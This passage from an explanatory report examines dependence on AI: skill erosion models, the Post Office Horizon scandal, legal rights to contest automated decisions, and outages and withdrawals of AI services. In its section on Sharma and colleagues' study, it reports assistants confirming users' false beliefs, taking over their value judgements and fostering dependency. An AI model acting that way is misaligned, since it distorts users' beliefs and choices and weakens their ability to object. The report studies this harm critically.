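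Recovery works differently in two other models. In *The Augmentation Trap*, Caosun and Aral (2026) study a decision-maker who chooses how much a worker uses AI, and who may accept the loss of skill even after foreseeing it. *The Capability Transfer* (2026), which builds on their work, reproduces their skill equation. In that equation, a worker who stops using AI regains a fixed proportion of her remaining lost skill in each period, and there is no threshold. If she regains half of her lost skill in the first year, she regains half of the rest in the second.

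Battu (2026), in *Automation and the Depreciation of Adaptive Capacity*, is more pessimistic. He studies adaptive capacity, the ability to explore and solve unfamiliar problems. He assumes that practice builds it much less effectively when little of it remains, because people also need mentors, shared routines and some existing knowledge. In his main example, an organisation that has fallen below about 5% of full adaptive capacity keeps declining even after it stops using AI, and it needs deliberate retraining to get back above that level. Battu notes that recovery would be smooth under a different assumption about how practice builds capacity.

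| Model | What happens after people stop using AI |
|---|---|
| Caosun and Aral | Skill recovers steadily, fastest at the start |
| Huang and Vishnoi | Skill recovers fully, but slowly at first if almost none is left |
| Park and colleagues | Skill recovers even from zero, reaching half in about $4.6/\alpha$ |
| Battu | Capacity recovers only if enough of it is left |

Battu's model is the only one in which a loss of skill can persist after the AI that caused it is gone. This happens only because he assumes that people need help to relearn and that the help may no longer be available. Whether people could recover a real skill therefore depends heavily on who is still around to teach it.

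### Teachers, manuals and outside experts

The models leave out most of the ways people recover lost skills. The housing office could hire a retired official, borrow staff from another town or read the housing rules. The staff at AccComp, the Finnish accounting firm, relearned their work from public rules, and Klarna rehired people who could already talk to customers. A country short of radiologists could recruit some from abroad, unless other countries had lost the same skill.

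In Park and colleagues' equations, the single number $\varepsilon$ represents all of this. Raising it from 0.01 to 0.25 shortens their reported recovery time from 77.8 units to 28. Some of their simulations also replace 2% of the population at each step with newcomers whose skill equals the current average. As older people lose a skill, the young start out without it, as if there were no schools. When the researchers instead gave newcomers a fixed skill of 0.5, skills still declined, but more slowly.

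A profession's average skill also leaves out how that skill is distributed. If half the members are fully competent and the rest know nothing, the average is the same as if everyone were half competent, but the profession could probably recover much faster because it still has people who can teach.

Written instructions may not be enough to recover a lost skill. Around 1989, the United States stopped making Fogbank, a classified material used in its nuclear warheads. When it needed more in the 2000s, it had few records of the process, and most of the experienced staff had left. Engineers made the material again after years of delay and tens of millions of dollars in spending. They discovered that the original process had relied on an impurity in one of the ingredients. The first team hadn't known that the impurity mattered, so they couldn't have written that down.

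The AI could also help people relearn while it still works. Battu's model allows for systems that build capacity by making people explore more, for example by offering competing explanations that the user has to judge. This wouldn't help much after a sudden failure, but an office that wanted to leave its supplier could retrain its staff with the old system before switching it off.

### When the junior posts go

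When AI takes over a profession's easy cases, employers may stop hiring trainees, leaving no one to become its experts in twenty years. *Short-Term Gain, Long-Term Fragility* (2026) uses the term "capability debt" for maintaining visible output while depleting the skills and apprenticeships behind it. The paper makes an argument without employment figures, so it can't show how many jobs AI has removed. But simple arithmetic shows how such a debt could stay hidden.

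An invented profession has 900 specialists. Each trains for six years and then works for thirty, so every year 30 retire and 30 qualify. Then employers stop taking trainees because AI does the junior work:

| Years after employers stop taking trainees | Specialists | What is happening |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 900 | The last trainees have just qualified |
| 12 | 720 | Employers change their minds and take 60 trainees a year |
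| 18 | 540 | The first of the new trainees qualify |
| 30 | 900 | The profession is back to its old size |

Nothing seems to change for the first six years. The low point comes six years after employers recognise their mistake, and making up the loss then takes twelve years of doubled recruitment. If employers never changed their minds, the last specialist would retire in year 36. After that, anyone who wanted to revive the profession would have to learn it from documents, foreign experts or the AI itself.

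These delays occur even if nobody forgets anything. Every specialist in the example stays fully competent until she retires, so testing working specialists would miss the problem, while counting trainees would reveal it in the first year.

Employers may have little reason to prevent this, because a junior they pay to train can take her skill to a competitor. They may also not notice a problem in their output. Aouad, Lykouris and Zhong (2026), in *Human-AI Productivity Paradoxes*, show how AI can help every worker at her present level of skill and still lower total output in the long run, because it leaves more workers at the lower levels. Suppose that skilled workers produce 100 units each, unskilled workers produce 50, and four-fifths of the workers are skilled, so the average is 90. AI raises the figures to 105 and 65, but after some years only two-fifths of the workers are skilled. The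 average is then 81, even though anyone who tested the AI on either group would find that it helped.

A firm might adopt AI even if it understood the risk to its workers' skill. Siderius and co-authors (2026) model a firm that pays workers to use AI and check its output. According to Aouad and colleagues' summary, the most profitable arrangement may erode workers' skill in the long run.

But firms have some reasons to keep people in practice. *Managing the Human Fallback* (Singh, Ghosh and Dai, 2026) models a firm whose AI is better than its workers but sometimes fails. If workers can't leave, the firm gives the most practice to the least skilled, because they have the most to learn and it wants somebody to fall back on. As the AI becomes more reliable, the firm needs a fallback less and so has less reason to keep its workers in practice.

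If workers can change jobs, firms may also compete for them by offering work that builds skill. Shell, for example, requires early-career employees to frame a problem themselves before they use AI. In the model, though, this competition is strongest for workers who are already nearly as good as the AI. Firms may then shift practice away from the least skilled workers, who are the most likely to lose their skill permanently in Huang and Vishnoi's model.

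## Can people still contest what the system says or decides?

An office can keep all the skilled staff it needs and still leave an applicant stuck with a wrong decision. Suppose a housing office turns a woman down because its AI system has confused her income with her brother's. To get the mistake corrected, she needs four things:

- She has to know that the office used a system. Otherwise she may assume that an official read her file carefully.
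- She needs access to the records, including the income figure and where it came from.
- Someone with the authority to overrule the system has to look at her case.
- She has to be willing to object, which is harder if objecting costs money or could make things worse for her.

If any of these is missing, the others may not help her much. In the best-documented case of this kind, hundreds of people went to court over figures from a computer system that didn't use AI.

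### The Post Office and Horizon

Sub-postmasters run most British post offices as small businesses, under contract to the state-owned Post Office. In 1999 the Post Office began installing an accounting system called Horizon, which the technology company Fujitsu built and maintained. Horizon kept each branch's accounts and calculated how much cash and stock the branch should have. If the branch had less, the Post Office usually expected the sub-postmaster to pay the difference.

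Some of these shortfalls didn't exist. The Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry (2025), a public inquiry led by the retired judge Sir Wyn Williams, found that some Fujitsu employees knew before the launch that bugs in Horizon could create false losses. Sub-postmasters started complaining almost at once. But the Post Office kept insisting that the figures were accurate, and used them to demand money and prosecute people.

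A sub-postmaster could see that her accounts were short, but often couldn't find out why. A 2019 High Court judgment, published by the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry (2026), describes what she had to work with. She could look up individual transactions for six weeks, later extended to 60 days, and print them on a till roll. For a busy branch, one day's roll was so long that a Post Office witness used the size of the courtroom to convey its length. Keystrokes were recorded only in a central archive, and even the Post Office had to request them from Fujitsu, which charged for them. Horizon didn't warn users about bugs, and it had no way for a sub-postmaster to record that she disputed a figure.

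Fujitsu's staff could also add, change or delete transactions in a branch's accounts without the sub-postmaster knowing. A transaction they added could look as if she had entered it. Staff used one especially powerful type of access 2,175 times between 2009 and 2019. Fujitsu kept no logs of such access before 2009, and until July 2015 the logs recorded only when someone had logged on and off. So a sub-postmaster who suspected someone had altered her accounts had almost no chance of proving it.

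### The presumption that computers work

The law of evidence made her position worse. Until 2000, prosecutors in England and Wales who relied on a computer record had to show that the computer had been working properly. Parliament dropped this requirement, which many lawyers considered impractical, just as Horizon was spreading to branches. From then on, courts presumed that a computer was working properly unless there was evidence that it wasn't.

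Presuming that a computer works correctly may be reasonable for a speed camera that an independent laboratory tests, but a sub-postmaster needed evidence of faults in Horizon, and Fujitsu and the Post Office held nearly all of it. In England and Wales the Post Office was also the prosecutor, so it had a duty to disclose material that could help the defence. The Court of Appeal's *Richard Hawkes & Ors. v Post Office Limited* later referred to findings that concerns about Horizon had not been adequately investigated, not been fully disclosed to defendants, or both. In January 2025 the government asked for evidence on whether to change the presumption.

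Many defendants also had a good reason not to contest the charges. According to the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry, prosecutors probably charged many of them with both theft and false accounting. A competent lawyer would have explained that a conviction for theft probably meant prison, while a guilty plea to false accounting probably didn't. An innocent person could therefore plead guilty out of fear of prison, which gave the Post Office another conviction that seemed to confirm Horizon's figures.

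The Inquiry estimates that courts across the United Kingdom convicted about 1,000 people in cases that relied on Horizon evidence. Prosecutors failed to convict another 50 to 60 people. Many more people lost money or their businesses without going to court, and by mid-2025 about 10,000 were eligible for compensation. Families linked 13 suicides to Horizon. The Inquiry couldn't establish the cause of each death but considered the link a real possibility.

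### How the errors came out

Sub-postmasters made little progress until they acted together. In 2009 some of them founded the Justice for Subpostmasters Alliance, and about 555 people later sued the Post Office as a group. Suing together gave them enough money and legal weight to hire their own computing expert and examine thousands of Fujitsu's internal fault records. Richard Roll, a former Fujitsu engineer, testified that staff could alter branch accounts remotely, and the company's witnesses eventually agreed with him.

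The Post Office's expert accepted that there was strong evidence of at least 12 bugs with lasting effects on branch accounts. The judge, Mr Justice Fraser, found more, and concluded that the first version of Horizon, in use until 2010, was "not remotely robust". He didn't decide what had caused any particular sub-postmaster's shortfall.

Fraser's judgment also describes events inside the Post Office. In July 2016 its chief executive asked staff to look into one sub-postmaster's complaints. A manager called for an urgent review, but later that day told his colleagues to stand down. The same month, the board approved a strategy that described the organisation's computing as unfit for purpose, while the Post Office's lawyers told the claimants that past investigations had consistently pointed to mistakes or dishonesty in the branches.

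The Criminal Cases Review Commission, which sends possible miscarriages of justice back to the courts, studied Fraser's findings before referring the cases that the Court of Appeal decided in *Hamilton & Others v Post Office Ltd* (2021). The court quashed 39 of the 42 convictions. Guildhall Chambers' *The Post Office* (2024) explains that it did so because these people could not have had a fair trial and because prosecuting them at all was an affront to the public conscience. Parliament then passed a law in 2024 to quash convictions in bulk. It had cleared 611 by the time of a parliamentary report covered in The Justice Gap's *1,500 Post Office victims await compensation from ‘re-traumatising’ redress system* (2026), and claimants had received about £1.44 billion by the end of January 2026. The people responsible have faced fewer consequences so far. Computer Weekly's *Sir Alan Bates questions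 UK government commitment to Post Office criminal investigation* reported that police had interviewed under caution 13 of their 53 people of interest.

In July 2025, the Inquiry reported that every Post Office branch was still using a version of Horizon. The current version dates from 2017. Both experts in the court case considered it relatively robust, but Williams wrote that new evidence from Fujitsu and postmasters might cast doubt on this.

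### Who lost what

| | Monitor | Contest | Replace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sub-postmasters | Saw shortfalls but often couldn't trace them | Needed the Post Office to investigate | Could only give up the branch |
| Post Office | Relied on Fujitsu to diagnose faults | Could press Fujitsu, but often blamed sub-postmasters | Still used Horizon in July 2025 |
| Criminal courts | Presumed that the computer worked | Could acquit, and sometimes did | Had no say in the choice of system |

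Horizon is a clear case of disempowering dependence for sub-postmasters because it took away their ability to check the evidence against them. Before Horizon, most branches kept their accounts on paper, so a sub-postmaster could go back through much the same records as her accuser. The Post Office's misconduct lasted so long partly because the people it harmed had lost that access. Dependence was not the only cause, since an honest and curious Post Office could have used the same faulty software without sending anyone to prison. Its chair, Nigel Railton, accepted in Post Office's *We apologise unreservedly* that it "did not listen to postmasters".

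The Post Office's case is more mixed, because it needed Fujitsu to find faults but also chose not to look for them. The country as a whole kept some ability to contest the system, since campaigners, journalists, members of Parliament and judges eventually exposed it. That took about twenty years, too late for those who had already served their sentences or died.

### What the law gives people affected by AI

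European law now provides some of what the sub-postmasters lacked. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, has applied since May 2018. It gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The exceptions are decisions that a contract requires, that a law authorises or that the person has explicitly agreed to. Under the contract and consent exceptions, people still have the right to have a human step in, to give their side and to contest the result. A law that authorises automated decisions must include suitable safeguards.

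The word "solely" could exclude the housing office's decisions, because an official signs every draft. European data protection authorities have said that a token signature isn't enough human involvement, and that the person signing must have the authority and competence to change the decision. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice went further in a case about Schufa, a German credit agency, holding that calculating a credit score can itself count as an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on the score. An applicant might therefore have a claim even though an official signed the letter, but she would first have to find out how much influence the official had over the decision.

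Article 14 of the EU's AI Act deals with this more directly by requiring developers of "high-risk" systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, resist the tendency to trust it automatically, and ignore or reverse its output. High-risk uses include hiring, credit scoring and decisions on public benefits, so the rules would probably cover the housing office.

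Under Article 86, a person can ask whoever used such a system for a clear explanation of its role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects on her that she thinks have harmed her health, safety or fundamental rights. Unlike Article 22, Article 86 also covers decisions in which a human took a real part. But it only entitles her to an explanation, so she needs some other law to get the decision changed.

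The housing applicant can't yet rely on much of this. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect in July 2026 and postponed the main rules for high-risk systems days before they were due to start. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. Article 14 will apply from the earlier date to uses such as hiring and benefits, and from the later one to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Article 86 is in a different chapter and has formally applied since 2 August 2026. But it covers only high-risk systems, and the rules defining them don't apply until December 2027, so it probably has little practical use before then.

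### A reviewer who can't disagree

The value of a right to human review depends on how carefully the reviewer checks each case. An official who has to sign 60 drafts in a seven-hour day has seven minutes for each. If it takes half an hour to read a file properly, she can read only 14 and has to trust the system on the other 46. Checking every draft properly would require more than four times as many officials, which would eliminate much of the saving that justified buying the system.

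Giving the reviewer more time won't help if she no longer knows how to decide a case herself, or if all her evidence comes from the system. An investigator who checked a Horizon shortfall against Horizon's own records could work carefully all week and still reach the same wrong number. In the case of the woman with her brother's income, the reviewer needs the woman's payslips, because rereading the AI's summary would only repeat the mistake.

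The workplace may also discourage disagreement with the software. An official can blame the software if she accepts a bad draft, but the mistake is hers if she rejects a draft denying a family help and the family later turns out not to qualify.

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 such policies. He concluded that people mostly can't do what the policies ask of them, and that the promise of oversight can make governments more comfortable about using faulty algorithms. He proposed requiring agencies to produce evidence that oversight works before they rely on it. One simple piece of evidence would be how often reviewers catch errors planted in the drafts.

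### When the user is the only reviewer

Most conversations with a chatbot don't involve an official decision. The user gets advice and decides whether to follow it, so she is usually the only person who could object. The 1.5 million conversations that Sharma and colleagues analysed show how this can go wrong. They were consumer conversations with Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025. The study's definition of disempowerment depends on a person's own values, which a transcript rarely reveals, so the researchers mainly measured the potential for three kinds of harm:

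- **Reality distortion**, for example when the assistant confirms a user's belief that government agents are following him.
- **Value judgement distortion**, for example when a user lets the assistant decide whether her partner is a bad person.
- **Action distortion**, for example when a user sends a breakup message that the assistant wrote word for word.

They rated each kind as absent, mild, moderate or severe. Severe reality distortion potential appeared in 0.076% of conversations. The other two kinds were rarer, but each appeared in more than 0.01%. Moderate or severe potential of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle, but in less than 1% of those on software development. Fewer conversations showed signs that harm had already happened. Users seemed to have adopted a distorted belief in 0.048% of all conversations and to have acted against their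 own values in 0.018%.

The study also rated "reliance and dependency", which it treated as a risk factor for disempowerment, not a form of it. Severe dependency, where users couldn't get through the day without the assistant, also occurred in more than one conversation in 10,000. Some users asked whether to shower or eat first, and worried about running out of messages. Among 3,850 conversations with moderate or severe dependency, most users had some human support but felt it left gaps. In about a quarter, that support had collapsed or the user had rejected it. Conversations with more dependency also tended to have more potential for disempowerment, but this doesn't show which caused the other.

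Users rarely pushed back. Most of those who had adopted a distorted belief still held it at the end of the conversation. In a separate set of more than 500,000 rated conversations, users gave a thumbs-up more often than average when they had apparently come to believe something false, and less often when they had sent a message and regretted it. A thumbs-down is an easy way to complain, but people use it only when they know something has gone wrong. In *From Diagnosis to Inoculation*, Komissarov (2026) suggests teaching people to question AI by letting them experience its mistakes in class, but he hasn't yet tested this idea rigorously.

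AI companies often train their models on people's preferences, so these ratings could make the problem worse. Sharma and colleagues tested this with a preference model, a program that scores possible replies during training. They took 360 artificial prompts that invited disempowering answers, had Claude generate 32 replies to each, and used the preference model to choose among them. The chosen replies were disempowering about as often as the full set, so the preference model neither encouraged the behavior much nor filtered it out.

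The severe rates are less precise than they look, because Claude models rated the conversations. One model screened out irrelevant conversations and a stronger one, Claude Opus 4.5, classified the rest. More than 95% of its ratings were within one level of a human's, but the scale has only four levels, and a rating of "severe" meets that standard when a human chose "moderate". Errors matter more when the events are rare. A rate of 0.076% in 1.5 million conversations is about 1,140 cases. If the model wrongly labelled one conversation in 2,000 as severe, that would produce about 750 of them.

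The study could also have undercounted these cases, because the screening step lost about a tenth of the conversations it should have kept, and users who came to regret something may never have gone back to tell Claude. The sample covers one week and one company's product, and most of the evidence came from that company's own models. The study is useful for showing what these conversations look like and where they are most common, but measuring how many people have lost the ability to disagree with an assistant would require following the same people over time.

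### Is it rational to defer?

Sharma and colleagues don't think deference is bad in itself. Patients defer to doctors, usually for good reason. If an AI system is more accurate than its user, the user will often do better by accepting its answers than by disputing them.

Suppose that a system gets 95% of yes-or-no housing decisions right, an official gets 85% right, and their mistakes are unrelated. In 1,000 cases, they will disagree about 185 times. The system will be right in about 142 of those cases and the official in about 43. If the official overrules the system every time they disagree, about 150 decisions will be wrong, compared with about 50 if she never overrules it.

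But those 43 cases are most of the system's 50 mistakes. If a colleague with more time examined all 185 disagreements and got nine in ten of them right, wrong decisions would fall to about 26. The official's opinion is therefore useful even though she is less often right than the system, provided she forms it before she sees the draft. Her opinion would also help the office notice if the system got worse. If the system's accuracy fell to 80%, disagreements would rise from 185 to 290 per 1,000 cases, and the office could see that rise before anyone had worked out who was right. Real people and AI systems often find the same cases difficult, so the benefits would probably be smaller in practice.

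The philosopher Joseph Raz defended deference on similar grounds in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986). Roughly, he thought that an authority is legitimate if people act on good reasons more reliably by following it than by judging for themselves. But he also distinguished clear mistakes from large ones. If someone adds up a column of whole numbers and gets a fraction, anyone can see the mistake, however small. If the total is wrong by several thousand, finding the mistake may require checking every step. People can safely defer to a system that makes only clear mistakes, but if its mistakes can be hard to see, somebody has to be able to check its work.

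Horizon often made the other kind. It also shows how a very accurate system can still be poor evidence in a dispute. If software faults created a false shortfall in one monthly account in 5,000, and theft created a real shortfall equally often, the system would get 99.98% of accounts right. But any given shortfall would be as likely to come from a software fault as from theft. The presumption that computers work was reasonable for most of Horizon's sums, but prosecutors brought cases only where there was a shortfall.

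A sub-postmaster was also much worse at arithmetic than Horizon, but she knew whether she had taken the money. Someone usually less accurate than a system may still know the one fact it has wrong, and an office can learn that fact only by listening to her. Most objections will probably be mistaken, as about three-quarters of the official's disagreements were, and the office will have to pay for the time it takes to check them.

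## Can users leave, and does the number of providers matter?

A customer whose objections change nothing can try to leave by switching to another provider of the same technology or by giving up the technology altogether. Either can be easy while the other is nearly impossible.

A hypothetical translation agency has 12 translators, who each correct 8,000 words of AI output a day, or 96,000 in total. Moving to a new AI provider would take about a week of changing settings and checking the new model's results on old documents. Without AI, each translator might manage 2,500 words a day, and the agency would need 39 translators to keep its contracts. The agency could switch providers every month and still be no closer to giving up AI, which makes it a small-scale example of Illich's radical monopoly.

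A user can be locked in to one provider without depending on its product. For example, a man whose AI running coach holds three years of his heart-rate data may have no way to move the data to a rival service, but he could delete the app and still go running.

People often don't know which kind of leaving they could manage until somebody takes a system away. Since 2023, several groups of AI users have lost a system this way or nearly lost one.

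### Italy's ChatGPT ban

On 31 March 2023, Italy's data protection authority announced a ban on ChatGPT because it saw no legal basis for collecting so much personal data to train the system. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, blocked users in Italy and restored their access on 28 April. The service was four months old when the ban began, so few people can have forgotten how to work without it.

*The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023) compares more than 8,000 professional programmers in Italy and other European countries before and after Italy banned ChatGPT. It uses records from GitHub, a website where programmers store and publish code. Before the ban, Italians released software at about the same rate as the others at each hour of the day. Their output fell by about half in the first two working days after the ban, then recovered. The ban had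 almost no effect on activities that ChatGPT can't help with, such as adding a colleague to a project, which makes it more likely that losing ChatGPT caused the fall.

The recovery doesn't show that the programmers had learned to do without AI. Kreitmeir and Raschky also found increased use of tools for bypassing internet blocks. In a later paper, *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024), they point out that GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant that used OpenAI's technology, remained available throughout.

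The size of the loss is also uncertain. *Beyond Code* (2025) estimates that productivity in Italy fell by 8.7% immediately after the ban, and notes that the effect would look smaller because some people got round the ban. The later paper by Kreitmeir and Raschky, which covers more than 36,000 programmers, found that less experienced programmers briefly produced more and better code without ChatGPT, while experienced ones got less routine work done. The ban is therefore weak evidence about how much ChatGPT helped, but fairly good evidence that determined users can find a substitute within days.

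### The Pentagon's seven months without a clean break

The American military took much longer to replace Anthropic's Claude. Claude was the first advanced AI system in agencies doing classified work. It was also part of Maven Smart System, a platform run by the software company Palantir. Analysts use Maven to search satellite images and drone footage, then use language models to help identify possible targets.

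Anthropic's terms prohibited using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons, while the Pentagon wanted to use it for any lawful purpose. On 27 February 2026, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using the company's products, with six months to phase out existing uses. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said he would label the company a "supply chain risk", which would stop military contractors from using Claude in their work for the Pentagon.

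The order also affected people with no part in the dispute. The health department, a NASA laboratory and several national laboratories had already tried or adopted Claude under a government-wide agreement, which the government then cancelled, according to *U.S. Government Bans Use Of Anthropic Products*, a briefing by the law firm Taft.

Emil Michael, the Pentagon official in charge of research and engineering, warned in March that removing Claude would be hard. "This is not just Outlook where you could delete it from your desktop," he said (The Hans India, *Pentagon Flags Anthropic as Supply Chain Risk*). He later told reporters that about 90% of the classified work had moved to other models by 10 September (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). The Pentagon announced on 5 October that it had stopped using Anthropic's products, more than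 five weeks after its deadline.

Michael also said that the work on Maven had moved "months ago". That is hard to reconcile with a BBC report, which MyJoyOnline republished as *Pentagon stops using Anthropic AI tools after blacklisting company, BBC told*. People familiar with the matter told the BBC that the department was still using Claude widely in late September, including in operations against Iran, and that Claude was embedded in Maven. Lauren Kahn of Georgetown University, a former defence official, thought the delay showed that such systems are "not just plug and play".

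The replacements included OpenAI's ChatGPT and xAI's Grok. Michael said military users liked the newer ChatGPT better than Claude and found Grok much faster than either. Palantir's technology chief also said the change hadn't hampered operations (Belfiore, 2026, *Palantir affirme que le Pentagone n'utilise plus les modèles d'Anthropic*). Both men had reasons to make the change sound easy, and the Pentagon hasn't published what it cost.

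Michael admitted that relying on one model had been a mistake, whatever the merits of the dispute. Military Times' *Pentagon says it is labeling Anthropic a supply chain risk ‘effective immediately’* (2026) reported that the weapons maker Lockheed Martin expected "minimal impacts" in March because it didn't depend on a single provider of language models for any of its work.

The dispute was still in the courts at the end of 2026. In August a California judge ruled for Anthropic on one of the government's two designations. In September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one, and in November the government opposed a rehearing, as Foretek (2026) reported in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*. The Washington judges thought it mattered that Anthropic had trained the model and could in theory update it, according to Herbert Smith Freehills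 Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). Any customer of a hosted model has the same worry about the supplier's control over it, though few have the power to ban the supplier.

The Pentagon is about as powerful a customer as a company can have, yet it needed seven months to switch AI providers, and it never tried to give up AI altogether.

### Claude Fable 5 disappears for 19 days

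Anthropic released a new model, Claude Fable 5, on 9 June 2026. On 12 June, the US government ordered the company to stop all foreign nationals from using it or a related, more restricted model, Mythos 5. The order covered foreign nationals living in the United States, including Anthropic's employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to tell which users were foreign nationals, so it turned both models off for everyone (The Hacker News, *Anthropic Restores Claude Fable 5 After U.S. Lifts Jailbreak-Linked Export Controls*, 2026).

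Customers could still use Anthropic's other models. New conversations went to the customer's usual model or to Claude Opus 4.8, according to AM.ee's *USA käsib Anthropicul välismaalased parimatest AI mudelitest eemal hoida* (2026). Conversations already running on Fable 5 ended with an error, as did requests from software that had Fable 5 written into its code.

The government lifted the order on 30 June, and the model returned the next day on worse terms. Before the suspension, Anthropic had offered subscribers about two weeks of Fable 5 at no extra charge. Afterwards, they could use it until 7 July for up to half of their weekly allowance, and then had to pay twice the price of Opus 4.8, according to Rambler's *Пользователи оказались недовольны возвращением ИИ Fable 5* (2026). Some had upgraded just to try it. VTC News' *Người dùng Claude Fable 5 chật vật đòi tiền từ Anthropic* reports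 that Anthropic offered partial refunds to people who had bought or upgraded between 9 and 14 June. Customers in the EU found it easier to get their money back because European law lets them cancel an online purchase within 14 days.

For most people the suspension of Fable 5 was an annoyance, since they had managed without it until three days earlier. But it also shows the limits of having a second provider. Some businesses buy Claude through Amazon, Google or Microsoft. According to McCann (2026), in *Anthropic Restores Fable 5 and Mythos*, that didn't protect them from the suspension, and they had to wait longer than Anthropic's direct customers to get Fable 5 back. A British hospital with contracts for Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini could still lose all three if one government ordered the providers to cut it off.

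### The cutoff that Cursor escaped

Cursor is a program for writing code with AI models from several companies. SpaceX, which by then owned xAI, bought Cursor in August 2026. On 28 August, OpenAI announced in *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* that it would stop supplying its models to Cursor on 12 November. It said it couldn't trust Musk's companies to keep to its terms, and a clause in the contract let it cancel after a change of owner. It gave 76 days' notice, the most the contract provided for, and said it would not supply any new models in the meantime.

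Nobody lost access on 12 November, because OpenAI extended the arrangement that day without setting a new end date, according to Clubic's *OpenAI fait volte-face*. On 2 December the two companies announced a new agreement that added OpenAI's latest models to the program, by then renamed Grok Build. It includes stronger protections on how SpaceX may use the models, according to The Standard's *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models* (2026), but neither company has explained how these protections work.

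Losing access to OpenAI's models would probably have done Cursor limited damage. Cursor's chief executive, Michael Truell, said the models handled about 5% of Cursor's traffic, as quoted in International Business Times' *OpenAI to End Cursor Access to Its AI Models*. Developers who wanted those models could also have connected their own OpenAI accounts. But Truell also said Cursor had trusted OpenAI to be "neutral infrastructure", and OpenAI, unlike an electricity company, has no general duty to serve anyone.

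### Models that simply retire

Most withdrawals get much less attention. OpenAI gave six months' notice that GPT-5, o3 and several related models would stop working for software developers on 11 December 2026. Most programs only need the model's name changed in their code, according to TecAdmin's *GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and o3 Shutdown on 11 Dec 2026* (2026). But some customers had paid to train versions of these models on their own examples, and those versions stop working too.

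Replacing a model can also change the price a lot. Suppose the housing office uses GPT-5 mini to sort letters. Each month it sends the model 100 million tokens and receives 10 million back, which costs $45. The replacement that OpenAI recommends would cost $150, but a smaller new model would cost only $15. To find out whether the smaller model is good enough, the office has to test it on old letters, and it needs staff who still know how to sort letters to check the results.

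### Measuring concentration

Customers can switch only if there is another provider. Economists usually measure market concentration with the Herfindahl index, the sum of the squares of firms' percentage market shares. A monopoly scores 100² = 10,000, and a market split equally among a hundred firms scores 100. Squaring the shares gives large firms disproportionate weight.

Menlo Ventures, an investment firm that owns part of Anthropic, estimated in December 2025 how businesses divided their spending on access to language models. Anthropic had 40%, OpenAI 27%, Google 21% and everyone else 12%. The three largest firms contribute

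$$40^2 + 27^2 + 21^2 = 1{,}600 + 729 + 441 = 2{,}770$$

The remaining 12% would add 144 to the index if one firm held it all, but only 12 if twelve firms held 1% each. The index is therefore between 2,782 and 2,914, so the market is about as concentrated as one with three or four equal firms. American competition authorities call a market highly concentrated if its index is above 1,800.

However, the index covers only one point in time. Two years earlier, Menlo had put OpenAI's share at 50% and Anthropic's at 12%, so leading the market had not protected OpenAI from losing share. Much of the shift may have come from new customers and new uses rather than from existing customers switching. In another Menlo survey from 2025, only 11% of respondents had changed providers in the past year, while 66% had moved to a newer model from the same provider.

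Other parts of the industry are even more concentrated. The figures below come from the web analytics firm Similarweb, Menlo, the market researchers Synergy Research Group and TrendForce, and Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress. They measure different things, and all are about a year old, which is a long time in this industry.

| What customers need | Largest suppliers | Index from these suppliers alone |
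|---|---|---|
| Chatbot websites (visits, January 2026) | ChatGPT 64.5%, Gemini 21.5% | 4,620 |
| Models for businesses (spending, 2025) | Anthropic 40%, OpenAI 27%, Google 21% | 2,770 |
| Cloud computing (revenue, late 2025) | Amazon 28%, Microsoft 21%, Google 14% | 1,420 |
| AI chips (installed computing power, about the end of 2025) | Nvidia, about 60% | 3,600 |
| Contract chip manufacturing (revenue, third quarter of 2025) | TSMC 71% | 5,040 |
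| Machines that print the most advanced chips | ASML 100% | 10,000 |

Cloud companies have ties to the other layers that aren't reflected in the cloud's concentration score, which makes the cloud look like the least concentrated layer. Google also makes Gemini and designs its own AI chips, Microsoft owns a large stake in OpenAI, and both Amazon and Google have invested heavily in Anthropic.

### Six applications, one model

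Counting applications can easily overstate how much choice users have. Suppose six applications for drafting housing decisions each have a sixth of the market. The Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which measures concentration by adding the squares of the market shares, is 6 × 16.7², or about 1,670. This is below the American threshold for high concentration. But if four of the applications use one company's model and two use another's, the model shares are 67% and 33%, and the index for models is about 5,560. If both models run in the same cloud, the index for cloud providers is 10,000, the maximum.

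A town that switches from one of these applications to another may get a better interface and contract while the same model still writes its drafts. In 2026, for example, Meta and Microsoft told their staff to use less Claude and more of the companies' own tools to save money, according to a report summarised in Punto Informatico's *Claude di Anthropic non viene più usato dal Pentagono*. Microsoft's own tool is Copilot, to which it had added Claude models in 2025, so staff who switched to Copilot may still have been using Claude.

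Competing AI services can also fail together when they share a supplier. On 18 November 2025, a faulty file disrupted Cloudflare, a company that protects websites and carries their traffic, and both ChatGPT and Claude became unavailable to many users for several hours. An office that kept one as a backup for the other might have thought it was well prepared, because they came from different companies and used different models. Cloudflare isn't a model maker, a large cloud provider or a chip company, so readers of the table above could also overlook this shared dependence.

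Nvidia and its main rivals, including Google and Amazon, rely on TSMC to manufacture their most advanced AI chips, mostly in Taiwan. If TSMC's factories stopped, existing chips would keep working, so chatbots wouldn't go down immediately. But every AI company would find it hard to expand or to replace worn-out machines, and customers couldn't avoid the problem by switching providers.

Market concentration does not directly measure disempowering dependence. A local electricity network scores 10,000, the maximum on the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index, yet relying on it is ordinary dependence. A high score matters more in AI because AI providers have few of a power company's duties.

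### Is a second model a real check?

A second provider can keep an office working during an outage or give the office bargaining power. It might also help catch the first provider's errors, but only if the two systems tend to make mistakes on different cases.

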